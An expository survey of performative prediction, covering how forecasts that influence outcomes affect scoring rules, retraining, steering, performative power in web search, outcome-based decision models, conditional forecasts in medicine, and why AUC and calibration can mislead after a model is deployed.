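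With two possible outcomes and squared error, the best-scoring forecast can miss the true probability by at most half the strength of the effect. At the lender's strength of 0.20, that limit is 10 percentage points, which is how far the forecast misses for the safer borrowers in the table. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, with 948 randomly generated responses. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 0.138. These are toy models with linear responses, so the results are weak evidence of how far a real forecaster would stray.

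For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct scoring rules that a principal can use if it knows a limit on the forecaster's influence. These rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as the principal wants. But the stakes become extremely uneven, with perhaps millions of dollars riding on accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and that no such rule exists for three or more outcomes.

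Other remedies change what the principal observes or rewards. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the usual model and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes scoring forecasters on an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the true distribution that follows it. For the lender, one such estimate is the product of the errors on two unrelated borrowers who received the same report. Its average is (p − q)², without the p(1 − p) term that made distortion worthwhile, so the best report is again 37.5%. However, this score is noisier, and a forecaster can still choose freely among forecasts that would all come true.

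### Ways to find the optimum

A lender that wants the lowest performative risk has to learn how borrowers would respond to reports it has never issued. The main methods date from 2021 to 2024 and differ in what they assume about the borrowers' response.

The most direct method is performative gradient descent, which Izzo and colleagues proposed in 2021. Gradient descent lowers a model's error by changing its parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Ordinary retraining treats the outcomes as given, so it stops at 37.5%, where no change would reduce the error on those outcomes. Performative gradient descent also estimates how the outcomes will change with the model, based on the changes between recent deployments. If 36% defaulted after a report of 30% and 38% after a report of 40%, the estimated effect is 0.20, and the lender can work out that a report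 slightly below 37.5% will have lower error. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Izzo and colleagues assume that the population is a mixture of bell curves whose centres move with the model while their shapes stay fixed.

Small steps lead to the optimum only if the performative risk has no other low point to get stuck in. Miller and colleagues found two conditions that together guarantee this. First, the sensitivity ε must be below γ/2β, half the limit under which retraining settles down. Second, the population that a model halfway between two others produces must be at least as easy to predict as an even mixture of the populations those two produce. The first lender meets both conditions. The lender with an effect of 0.60 fails the first condition, and small steps take it to 0% if it starts from a report of 49%, but to 100% if it starts from 51%.

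Miller and colleagues' own method has two stages. The lender first deploys a range of models to estimate how the data shift, then uses the estimate to calculate the best model without further trials. The method assumes a simple form of response, such as one in which everyone's data move by a fixed multiple of the model's parameters. It also needs a lot of data when the effect is weak. Suppose the first lender gives a thousand borrowers a report of 30% and another thousand a report of 40%. The true difference in default rates is 2 percentage points, but the standard error of the measured difference is about 2.2 points, so the lender could easily conclude that its reports prevent defaults. To estimate the effect to within about 0.05, it would need nearly 19,000 borrowers at each report, and the estimate would reduce its error by less than half a per cent.

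In 2022, Jagadeesan and colleagues dropped the assumption of a simple response and asked how a lender can explore different models without adding much error. They measure the added error by *regret*, the total extra error from all the models the lender deploys compared with always having used the best one. Their method uses the outcomes of all the lender's borrowers, not only the lender's own error score. Suppose the lender reports 40% and 38% default, for an error of 0.236. On the same borrowers, a report of 10% would have had an error of 0.314. If the lender knows that the effect is no stronger than 0.20, then switching to 10% could reduce that 0.314 by at most 0.048, to 0.266. This is still higher than 0.236, so the lender can rule out a report of 10% without trying it.

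After T deployments, the regret grows no faster than roughly

√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (Lε)^(d/(d+2)),

where L limits how quickly the loss can change with the data, and d is a measure of the problem's complexity that is at most the number of parameters. When predictions have no effect (ε = 0), only the first term remains. Otherwise the second dominates, and it grows almost as fast as T itself when d is large. With d = 10, halving the average regret per deployment can take about 4,000 times as many deployments. A bank that updates its credit model every quarter doesn't have that long.

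Lin and Zrnic's practical solution is to use a model of the response that may be wrong. The lender might assume a straight line when the true response is a curve. Part of the resulting error remains however much data the lender collects, but the rest shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that when data are scarce and the assumed model is not too far off, this approach can beat methods that assume almost nothing. Lenders and schools seem most likely to be in that situation, though they can't tell how far off their assumed model is without testing it on reports outside their usual range.

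### Changing people and learning from them

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined what a forecaster can achieve with limited data and ordinary training methods. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) gives a way to minimise performative risk directly from a sample when the outcomes respond linearly to a yes-or-no classifier. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (2025) studies regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting noise, and finds that the best penalty depends on the performative effect. For example, the penalty should be lighter if people's reactions already weaken a feature's influence. A bank that only ever retrains could adjust the penalty to bring its stable model closer to the optimum, though some excess error almost always remains. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026)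 analyses how far a stable model can be from the optimum when the bank also guards against errors in its assumptions about the population.

A more basic difficulty is that a model can change the data used to retrain it. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employment agency that tries a model on some job seekers before using it across Germany. The model predicts who will stay unemployed for a long time, and the agency sends those people on training courses. If the courses work, the people in the trial no longer resemble job seekers elsewhere, so a model retrained on them may do badly in the rest of the country.

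Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how badly results from a sample can misrepresent people outside it. In the worst case, people in the sample behave so as to confirm the predictions while everyone else behaves so as to defeat them. The limits grow with m/n, the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the predictions. Rodemann and colleagues call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, because the more people an agency helps, the less it can learn from its records about people it hasn't yet met.

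They illustrate the limits with German labour-market records. In one cohort of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (about 3%) had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's error on the wider population would exceed its error on the sample by no more than 0.30 on the logarithmic scale. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of this limit and the changed 3% for 0.29. In a second cohort of 41,585, they simulated sending between 1% and 50% of people on courses that always led to a job, and the limit rose as the share increased.

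The theorem covers nearly any smooth response, so the limits are loose. A forecaster who gives everyone a 50% chance has a logarithmic error of only 0.69, so a possible gap of 0.30 is very large. Rodemann and colleagues stress that this is an illustration, since a real application would need records of past predictions, which agencies rarely keep. Some of the 1,816 may have changed for reasons unrelated to any prediction. Their practical advice is more useful than the 0.30 figure. An agency that wants the strongest guarantee for new people should deploy the model it trained before anyone reacted, and use the later, altered samples to estimate how strongly people will react.

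### Low error through steering

A new model can have lower error than the old one without forecasting better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show why by splitting the new model's performative risk into its error on the data that the current model produces and the change in that error once the new model has altered the data. Reducing the first part is *learning* and reducing the second is *steering*. Suppose the first lender lowers its predicted default rate from 37.5% to 33.3%. On its present borrowers the new prediction is worse, with an error of 0.2361 instead of 0.2344. The error falls to 0.2333 only because fewer borrowers default after the switch, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

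The definition of performative risk does not limit how the lender may influence borrowers' outcomes, or in which direction. The lender with an effect of 0.60 has the same error whether it reports a default risk of 0% or 100%, but 200 of every 1,000 borrowers default in the first case and 800 in the second. An auditor who knew only the two error figures could not tell which prediction led to more defaults.

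The danger depends on how far a firm can move people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this in 2022. A firm's *performative power* is the largest average change in people's outcomes that it could cause by any action in a given set:

P = the maximum, over actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

Here z(u) is person u's current outcome, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the firm took action f. If the first lender currently reports 37.5%, its most drastic action is to report 100%, which would raise the default rate to 50%. If a higher interest rate never prevents a default, the lender's performative power over these borrowers is 0.125.

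Under suitable conditions, steering can reduce a firm's error by at most a constant times its performative power, P, beyond what the firm achieves by fitting current data. A firm with no performative power can reduce its error only by learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a seller too small to affect the market price. In a simple economic model, a monopolist has the most performative power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. Being able to switch lenders therefore gives borrowers some protection against steering, although a borrower whom every lender scores with the same model can't really switch.

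In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in web search by testing how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging its results. The question came from the European Commission's case against Google, which led to a fine of 2.42 billion euros in 2017. The researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page on the user's computer. At each new search, the extension chose at random between the normal page and several altered ones, such as one with the first two results swapped or the advertisements hidden. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice.

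Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks with the extension installed, nearly all on Google. In its normal place, the first result got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, it got 24%, a loss of 44% of its traffic. Moving it down two places reduced its traffic by more than half. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, a one-place demotion and the presence of advertisements and boxes together reduced its traffic by 66%.

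Random assignment makes these effects credible for the people in the study. The researchers recruited them personally, so they may not be typical users. The 66% figure also comes from only about 3% of the clicks. But the Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place demotion in British data. The numbers are a lower limit on Google's power, since the extension made only a few mild changes.

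On average, whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would therefore have found that its own data nearly confirmed each of these rankings, which is why Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. Google's order still seemed to reflect relevance, because its preferred first result drew more clicks in the top position than its replacements did. So both learning and steering contributed to the clicks, and an ordinary click log would not have separated them. The experiment measured how much power Google had, but did not test whether Google used that power to make its predictions more accurate.

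Steering is sometimes desirable. The employment agency predicts long-term unemployment so that it can make the prediction false, and it would fail its clients if it withheld help to keep its predictions accurate. Even the first lender's distorted report of 33.3% leads to fewer defaults than an honest report of 37.5%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that institutions can use predictions to pursue social goals as well as commercial ones.

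When a lender minimises squared error alone, its steering helps borrowers who start with a default rate below 50% and hurts those who start above it, who have the most to lose. The lender could correct this by adding a penalty for defaults. If it minimised the squared error plus half the default rate, its best report for the very risky group would fall from 66.7% to 58.3%, and 617 borrowers in a thousand would default instead of 633. But the lender would have to decide how much accuracy to give up to prevent a default, and data on its forecasting errors can't settle that.

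## The view that a prediction is a treatment and should be judged by outcomes

A lender that cares only about preventing defaults has no reason to trade that goal off against accuracy. It can treat the score like a drug and ask how each borrower would fare under every score it could issue. Kim and Perdomo take this approach, and researchers who study cause and effect in medicine want hospitals to judge risk models in much the same way.

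Kim and Perdomo write the response function as

p*(x, ŷ) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)),

which is the chance of the outcome for a person with features x if the institution issues the prediction ŷ. For the first lender's riskier borrowers, p* is the familiar 0.30 + 0.20q. A lender that knows p* can work out the best report for any goal. It expresses the goal as a loss ℓ(x, ŷ, y), which measures how bad each combination of person, report and outcome is, and for each person it chooses

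f*(x) = the ŷ that minimises the average of ℓ(x, ŷ, Y), with Y drawn from p*(x, ŷ).

The lender doesn't have to keep revising its choice as borrowers react, because p* already includes their reaction to every report. It also chooses separately for each person, so its choices remain the best ones if the mix of applicants changes. For the riskier borrowers, four goals give four different reports:

| Goal | What the lender minimises | Best report | Defaults that follow |
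|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Squared error | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Accuracy and fewer defaults | Squared error plus half the default rate | 25% | 35% |
| Fewest defaults | Default rate | 0% | 30% |
| Most defaults | Repayment rate | 100% | 50% |

The last row might suit a lender that earns more from late fees and seized collateral than from repayment. All four reports come from the same p*, so a lender could change its goal without collecting new data. Methods for minimising performative risk fix the goal at the start, so a lender that changed its goal would have to train a new model.

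### One model for many goals

In practice nobody knows p*, and it may be too complicated to learn. Kim and Perdomo therefore look for a *performative omnipredictor*, a single model that can be used in place of p* to make a nearly best decision for every goal on a chosen list. "Nearly best" means at most slightly worse than the best rule in some chosen class, such as all rules that fit on a one-page flow chart. The goals may conflict, so the same model could serve a lender that wants fewer defaults and one that wants more.

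"Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity" proves that an omnipredictor always exists under outcome performativity if the losses are bounded and the number of possible reports is finite. Its size depends on how complicated the goals and rules are, but not on how complicated people's responses are. This is possible because the model only has to give roughly the right average loss for each rule, not be right about each person. If all its estimates are within 0.01 of the true average loss, the rule it ranks best can be at most 0.02 worse than any other, because the estimate for that rule may be 0.01 too low and the estimate for the other 0.01 too high.

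The algorithm that builds the model starts with a probability of 50% for everybody under every report. It then searches for a rule whose real average loss differs from the model's estimate by more than the margin ε. When it finds one, it corrects the probabilities for the people and reports involved, and searches again. With k possible reports and losses between 0 and 1, it makes at most k/ε² corrections.

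Fitting an ordinary statistical model to the responses can fail badly. Kim and Perdomo give an abstract example, which we can adapt to pupils. Suppose a warning raises the chance of graduating from 30% to 70% for half of them, but discourages the other half and lowers their chance from 70% to 30%. If a school issues warnings at random and fits a logistic regression with one weight for the type of pupil and one for the warning, both weights are zero and the model predicts 50% for everyone. An omnipredictor would avoid this mistake if its class of rules included "warn only the first half", because the search would find that 70% graduate under that rule. A regression with a term for the combination of pupil type and warning would also work here, but a school rarely knows in advance which combinations matter.

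To check a rule, the algorithm needs an estimate of how the rule would perform, even if nobody has ever used it. The learning theorem therefore assumes that the lender has assigned reports at random. If every borrower had the same chance of receiving each report, the lender can evaluate a rule using only the borrowers whose random report matched the one the rule would have given. One experiment can test every rule this way. With two possible reports, Kim and Perdomo's bound implies that about 63,000 borrowers are enough to estimate the losses of a million rules under ten goals to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. Testing a thousand times as many rules would take only about 85,000 borrowers.

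Ordinary lending records are much less useful for this, because riskier borrowers have rarely or never received low reports. Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn an omnipredictor from such records. The lender doesn't have to assign every report with equal probability, as long as it knows the probabilities and any borrower could receive any report. But the experiment harms some borrowers. Reports spread evenly between 0% and 100% would lead to 400 defaults per thousand riskier borrowers, 25 more than if they all received the self-consistent report of 37.5%.

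The theory also leaves out gaming, since it assumes that predictions don't change features. It can allow for outside changes in who applies, such as an influx of riskier borrowers, if the designer lists the possible changes before training, but not for a recession that makes the same borrower more sensitive to her interest rate. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes a harder setting, in which people arrive one at a time and predictions can change their features as well as their outcomes, and leaves omniprediction in that setting to future work.

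### A score of zero

A lender whose only goal is fewer defaults would predict a 0% default rate for every group, although 10% of the safer borrowers, 30% of the riskier ones and 50% of the very risky ones would then default. An investor who read these predictions could not tell the safer loans from the riskier ones and would underestimate the risk in every group.

The main objection to judging predictions purely by their outcomes is that an institution that steers people with scores ends up publishing numbers it knows are untrue. Publishing false scores may also defeat its own purpose. The formula 0.30 + 0.20q applies while loan officers trust the score and use it to set interest rates. Once they notice that three in ten borrowers with a score of zero default, they may go back to their own judgment, and the lender will no longer be able to use the score to keep rates down. Similarly, if a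 school flagged every pupil to get them all tutoring, its counsellors might stop relying on the flags.

The best reply is that a lender that reports 0% to keep the interest rate low is making a decision about price and writing it down as a probability, rather than forecasting. Kim and Perdomo let ŷ stand for either a prediction or a decision, but the lender could publish the two separately. For the riskier borrowers, it would announce that 30% default at its lowest interest rate, 38% at the rate it now attaches to a score of 40%, and 50% at its highest. It would then charge the lowest rate, and 30% would default, as forecast. The borrowers would do as well as they did under the false report, and investors could believe the figures.

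### A forecast for each action

A set of forecasts like the lender's, one for each action that somebody might take, is a *conditional forecast*. Climate scientists publish conditional forecasts when they estimate future temperatures under several scenarios for emissions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* sets out when they escape the problems of a single published number. The key condition is *forecast-invariance*:

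P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where F is the forecast and A is the action. In words, once we know which action somebody took, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome.

The health ministry's forecasters could find no single figure that would come true. If they instead publish "80% without social distancing, 20% with it", both forecasts are right whatever the ministry does, so nobody has to search for a fixed point.

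Forecast-invariance holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the named action, and if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. It fails if the forecast also affects the outcome through people's beliefs. Suppose the warning of 80% frightens so many people into staying at home that the chance of an outbreak is only 50% even without official distancing, which makes the warning wrong. If the forecasters lower it to 50%, people may relax and push the chance up again, so Morgenstern's problem returns in the no-distancing half of the conditional forecast. The paper proves that if we know only which variables affect which, and the forecast can affect the outcome other than through the action, we can't be sure that any correct conditional forecast exists.

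Forecasters could include more variables, for example by giving a separate figure for each combination of official policy and number of people who stay at home. But the ministry controls only the policy, so it would still need to know how the public will react. The paper concedes that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice. It seems most plausible when a professional sees the forecast but the person it is about doesn't, as when a bank sets an interest rate without telling the borrower her score.

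Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a forecaster may have reason to give a false one. Suppose half of a group of struggling pupils would graduate with tutoring and a quarter with mentoring, and the school chooses whichever programme has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster reports 50% and 25%, the school chooses tutoring, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 20% for tutoring, the school chooses mentoring, a quarter of the pupils graduate as predicted, and the expected squared error falls to 0.19. The false forecast can't be checked against outcomes because no pupil receives tutoring.

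The paper's remedy is to pay the forecaster mainly for the outcome. If the school knows that the programmes' graduation rates differ by more than 20 percentage points, it can pay one unit for each graduate and add a bonus for accuracy of at most 0.2 units per pupil. The bonus is then too small for the forecaster to gain by misleading the school about which programme is better, but this scheme guarantees a true forecast only for the programme the school chooses.

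### Predictions under intervention in medicine

In medical research, a *prediction under intervention* estimates a patient's risk under each possible treatment. An ordinary clinical model estimates risk assuming that doctors will keep treating patients as they did in the past, even if the model is meant to change how they treat them. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been giving these patients intensive care, which kept their death rate down. A doctor who sent them home because of the low estimate would have put them in danger.

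Changing one of an ordinary model's inputs is not a sound way to get a prediction under intervention, although *Making predictions under interventions* describes it as a widespread habit in healthcare. A model based on more than 400,000 New Zealanders gives a certain woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure an 11% five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. If the doctor changes the entry for medication to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8%. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that the pills are very unlikely to cause the higher risk. The model leaves out past high blood pressure, which raises the risk and is common among people who take the pills.

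This is *confounding*, which means something affects both who receives a treatment and what happens to them. Forecast-invariance makes a true conditional forecast possible, but learning one from medical records also requires *unconfoundedness*. This means that, among patients with the same recorded features, whatever else decided who got the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it. A randomised trial guarantees this, though most trials are too small to produce separate estimates for many kinds of patient.

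Researchers also cannot simply add every variable they have. A British model of deaths from Covid-19, based on the records of more than 17 million adults, estimated a lower risk for current smokers than for non-smokers, probably because it also included respiratory diseases that smoking causes, which hid some of the harm. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers at first took the result to mean that smoking protected people, and France almost excluded smokers from its shielding policies.

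Restricting the data to patients who received the treatment doesn't help either. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes for patients on a form of heart-lung machine. Every study used only patients who had been on the machine, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to put a new patient on it.

British doctors use a model called QRISK to decide who should consider statins, usually people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is above 10%. But some of the people in the model's data started taking statins during those ten years, which *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* calls treatment drop-in. A patient may therefore have a low score because similar patients later took the drug that the doctor is now deciding whether to prescribe.

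*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* says that predictions under intervention prevent the loops in which doctors' responses to a model distort its later results. This is true as long as the prediction affects the outcome only through the treatment. If a poor prognosis also made staff less attentive to a patient whose treatment officially continued, the loop would remain.

Not every clinical prediction has to be causal. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that non-causal models are futile at best and harmful at worst, because these models are meant to estimate a patient's risk, not to show what would change it. Van Geloven and colleagues also accept non-causal models for planning care or offering psychological support. The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both can agree that a hospital may use a non-causal forecast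 to plan how many beds to provide, though it needs a causal one to decide whether a patient should have surgery.

### Risk and benefit

For people with particular features, the estimated effect of choosing one action over another is the difference between their risks under the two actions. For the lender's riskier borrowers, the highest interest rate raises the default rate by 20 percentage points compared with the lowest. Statisticians call this difference a *conditional average treatment effect*. Models that estimate it are often described as models of individual treatment effects. That description is too strong, because the estimate is an average over people who look alike in the records.

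In their 2025 review of prediction in social systems, Liu and colleagues write that such estimates require unconfoundedness and overlap, which means that people with the same features had some chance of receiving each action. The estimates also require that one person's outcome not depend on what others receive. This assumption could fail if an employment agency trained a whole town for the same few jobs. Effects are harder to estimate than risks, and harder to check because nobody receives both actions.

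Institutions often use people's risk to judge how much help would benefit them, and so help those with the worst outlook. This works only if those people also gain the most. Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that required unemployed people to use re-employment services if a model predicted they would spend a long time on benefits. A 2003 study of the programme found that the predicted time was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

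Even a perfect forecast may not show what kind of help somebody needs. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) considers students who need both enough free time and enough preparation to succeed. Suppose a quarter of 1,600 students lack time because of their jobs and, independently, a quarter lack preparation. Then 700 will fail: 300 who lack only time, 300 who lack only preparation, and 100 who lack both. A college that identified all 700 and tutored them would prevent 300 failures. If it knew only which 400 students lacked time, and gave them financial aid, it would also prevent 300 failures, while helping 400 students instead of 700. The paper proves that, in yes-or-no models of this kind, predicting the outcome is never the best guide to action unless a single action is decisive.

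### Who chooses the goal

Judging predictions by outcomes leaves open which outcomes count. If the lender's only goal were to minimize defaults, it should refuse every applicant, since people without loans can't default. A sensible goal has to include what borrowers gain from a loan, and somebody has to decide how much that is worth. Kim and Perdomo's method leaves this choice to whoever uses the model, so a lender could use it to help borrowers or to profit from late fees.

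Liu and colleagues argue that turning a social problem into a prediction problem is itself a policy intervention, because it promotes some goals over others. They want institutions to discuss those goals with the people affected before anyone looks at the data, because otherwise the choice of goals may depend on which records are available. For example, many American healthcare systems choose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs, because billing records contain costs and don't directly measure how ill people are.

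Liu and colleagues' example of supervised release in Cook County, Illinois, shows that the choice of whom to supervise can depend heavily on the goal. For a time, the county recommended supervision, in the form of electronic monitoring, for defendants with a high predicted risk of missing court or committing a new offence. Some official guidance favours the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably ensure that defendants appear, while other guidance favours giving scarce resources to the people least likely to succeed. Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision did more, on average, to get white defendants to court than Black or Hispanic defendants. A county that selected people by benefit would therefore monitor a different group from one that selected them by risk. They stress that their estimates are too rough to base a policy on, and that a county that wants to monitor riskier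 people more closely should defend that choice on moral grounds instead of presenting it as efficient.

In medicine, patients can make some of the choice themselves. van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, point out that two people with identical predictions may reasonably choose different treatments, because one cares more about living longer and the other about avoiding discomfort. They can make that choice if the hospital tells them what to expect under each treatment, but not if it gives them a single score already adjusted to steer them towards the longest survival.

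## Whether accuracy after deployment shows that a system helps

To find out whether a model helps patients, a hospital has to compare patients whose doctors used it with similar patients whose doctors did not, but hospitals rarely have such a comparison. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) explains that hospitals generally adopt a model because it was accurate in a validation study, and that the usual advice is to keep checking its accuracy once it is in use. Hospitals check discrimination, usually the AUC, much more often than calibration. But the AUC can rise because the model is harming patients, and it can fall because the model is helping them.

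### A clinic and a school

Both of these examples are invented, and each has two groups of equal size. A cancer clinic gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients to relieve their symptoms. Six months after treatment, 70% of those with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing tumours are alive. Because the treatment has side effects, the clinic decides to give it only to the patients a model predicts will live longest, and stops treating those with fast-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond best to radiation, so survival in that group falls to 30%, while survival in the other group, which is still treated, stays at 70%.

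When a model sorts people into only two groups, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who come from the group with the better forecast and the share of deaths that come from the group with the worse forecast. In this example, each group has 100 patients. Before the change, 70 of the 120 survivors had slow tumours (58%) and 50 of the 80 patients who died had fast ones (62.5%), so the AUC was 0.60. After the change, 70 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 70 of the 100 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC rose to 0.70, which makes the model look better even though 20 more patients died.

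In the school, 90% of one group of pupils graduate and 60% of the other. A model identifies the weaker group, the school tutors them, and their graduation rate rises to 80%. This raises the overall graduation rate from 75% to 85%, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A school board that looked only at the AUC might cancel the system even though it had helped.

The same thing happens with other numbers. If the good outcome happens to a share a of the group with the better forecast and a share b of the other, then

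AUC = ½ × [a/(a + b) + (1 − b)/(2 − a − b)].

Lowering b makes both fractions larger, so any harm to the group with the worse forecast raises the AUC, and any help to that group lowers it.

### Reading a change in AUC

The clinic is a version of the example with which van Amsterdam and colleagues open. They set out to describe exactly which models do harm without losing discrimination. In their setting, a model f predicts an outcome from a single yes-or-no feature x, and doctors treat a patient only if the prediction is above a threshold λ:

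π_f(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, and 0 otherwise.

A model is *harmful* to a group if the group's expected outcome is worse under π_f than under the earlier policy, π₀. It is *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. This differs from the sense of the word used so far, because a model can meet this definition by improving the prospects of people who already had a good forecast.

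They make three main assumptions. The earlier policy was the same for everybody, so doctors treated either all these patients or none of them. The new policy treats one group and not the other. And the mix of patients stays the same. It follows that only one group's treatment changes, so any change in AUC must come from that group. If we know which group it is and whether its outcomes have moved away from the other group's or towards them, we can work out whether the change did harm. There are eight cases:

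| Outcome the model predicts | Earlier policy | Whose treatment changes | AUC | Deployment was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (treat those likely to do well) | Treat everyone | People with a poor outlook lose it | Rises | Harmful |
| Good | Treat everyone | People with a poor outlook lose it | Falls | Beneficial |
| Good | Treat no one | People with a good outlook gain it | Rises | Beneficial |
| Good | Treat no one | People with a good outlook gain it | Falls | Harmful |
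| Bad (treat those at high risk) | Treat everyone | Low-risk people lose it | Rises | Beneficial |
| Bad | Treat everyone | Low-risk people lose it | Falls | Harmful |
| Bad | Treat no one | High-risk people gain it | Rises | Harmful |
| Bad | Treat no one | High-risk people gain it | Falls | Beneficial |

The clinic is in the first row. The school is in the last row if we treat its model as predicting dropout instead of graduation, which doesn't change the AUC. A rise in AUC is a good sign in half the rows and a bad sign in the rest.

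Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the model is always self-fulfilling, and if it makes the outcome less likely in both, the model never is. So if a hospital starts giving high-risk patients an effective preventive drug that nobody received before, the model's AUC must fall. These results hold whatever the model's AUC was on the historical data, so a good validation study does not protect patients from the clinic's mistake.

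To see whether this takes unusual conditions, they ran a numerical experiment on invented populations. The log-odds of the outcome were

β₀ + β_x x + β_t t + β_xt xt,

where x is the patient's group, t is 1 if the patient is treated, and the last term lets the treatment work better in one group than in the other. They varied the coefficients within ranges they considered reasonable and, in their main results, kept only treatments that help on average, because regulators seldom approve any others. Harmful self-fulfilling models turned up without extreme treatment effects and without large differences in effect between the groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1, about as much as in the clinic. The experiment used no patient data, so it can't tell us how often real hospitals make this mistake. They do think the risk is real in small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic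 scores specifically to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

### Calibration before and after

Calibration would have revealed the change in both examples. The clinic's model gave patients with fast tumours a 50% chance of survival and 30% survived, while the school's model gave its weaker pupils a 60% chance and 80% graduated. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about this. If a model is calibrated on the historical data and leads doctors to treat the two groups differently, it stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group x,

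π₀(x) = π_f(x), or P(Y = 1 | x, do(T = 1)) = P(Y = 1 | x, do(T = 0)).

If a prediction is calibrated for a group both before and after deployment, then either the group's treatment T did not change, or it changed without affecting the group's outcome rate. Calibration before deployment means that the prediction equals the old outcome rate, and calibration afterwards means that it equals the new one, so the two rates must be the same.

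The theorem is only about the outcome that the model predicts, so it does not support their conclusion that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. Suppose that radiotherapy had not affected the survival of patients with fast tumours. By withholding it, the clinic would have spared them the side effects without changing how long they lived. The model would have remained calibrated, and using it would have achieved what the clinic wanted.

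The theorem also assumes only two groups, each with its own prediction. Real models give the same score to many different people. If doctors stop treating everyone with a score of 50%, survival might rise to 70% among half of these patients, for whom the treatment was too harsh, and fall to 30% among the rest. Overall, 50% would still survive, so the model would still appear calibrated.

Still, calibration within groups is a better guide than the AUC. If nothing else has changed, the gap between a group's predicted and actual outcomes equals the effect of the new policy on that group, and its sign shows whether the policy did harm. Actual outcomes were 20 points below the prediction in the clinic, where the policy did harm, and 20 points above it in the school, where the policy helped. The check only works on a model calibrated to the old policy. If the clinic retrains its model, the gap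 disappears even though the policy is still doing harm.

### Where the table misleads

Real institutions seldom treat everyone or no one before they adopt a model. School counsellors, for example, already help the pupils they worry about or the ones who ask. Suppose another school used to tutor its stronger pupils because they volunteered. As before, 90% of the stronger pupils and 60% of the weaker ones graduated. The school then uses a model to move all the tutoring to the weaker group. Graduation falls to 70% among the stronger pupils and rises to only 65% among the weaker ones, and the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.53. Someone who forgot about the earlier tutoring would conclude from the last row of the table that the system helps, although the overall graduation rate has fallen from 75% to 67.5%.

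A change in the mix of people can also make accuracy misleading. If the clinic had kept its treatment the same but other hospitals had begun sending it more patients with slow tumours, so that these patients made up 90% of the total, the AUC would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.54.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave richer features and more realistic earlier policies to future work. They recommend the table only for checking whether a model may have done harm after a hospital deployed it without a proper evaluation. For new models, they want a trial that randomly assigns which caregivers can see the predictions. They are also wary of comparing patients' outcomes before and after deployment, because other policies may have changed at the same time. The table is most valuable as a counterexample, showing that even in the simplest possible setting, nobody can interpret a change in AUC without knowing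 who received treatment before.

### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

When a model becomes less accurate, the institution using it will usually want to retrain it on recent data. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019) that this may not be the best response. The more effective a model and the treatment it prompts, the faster the model will seem to deteriorate, because successful treatment breaks the link between the warning signs and the outcome.

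*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors respond to a high score with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient's blood pressure does not drop. The records then show a patient who had the warning signs but never developed dangerously low blood pressure. A model retrained on many such patients will associate those signs with fairly low risk, and staff who see the original model's apparent false alarms may stop trusting it.

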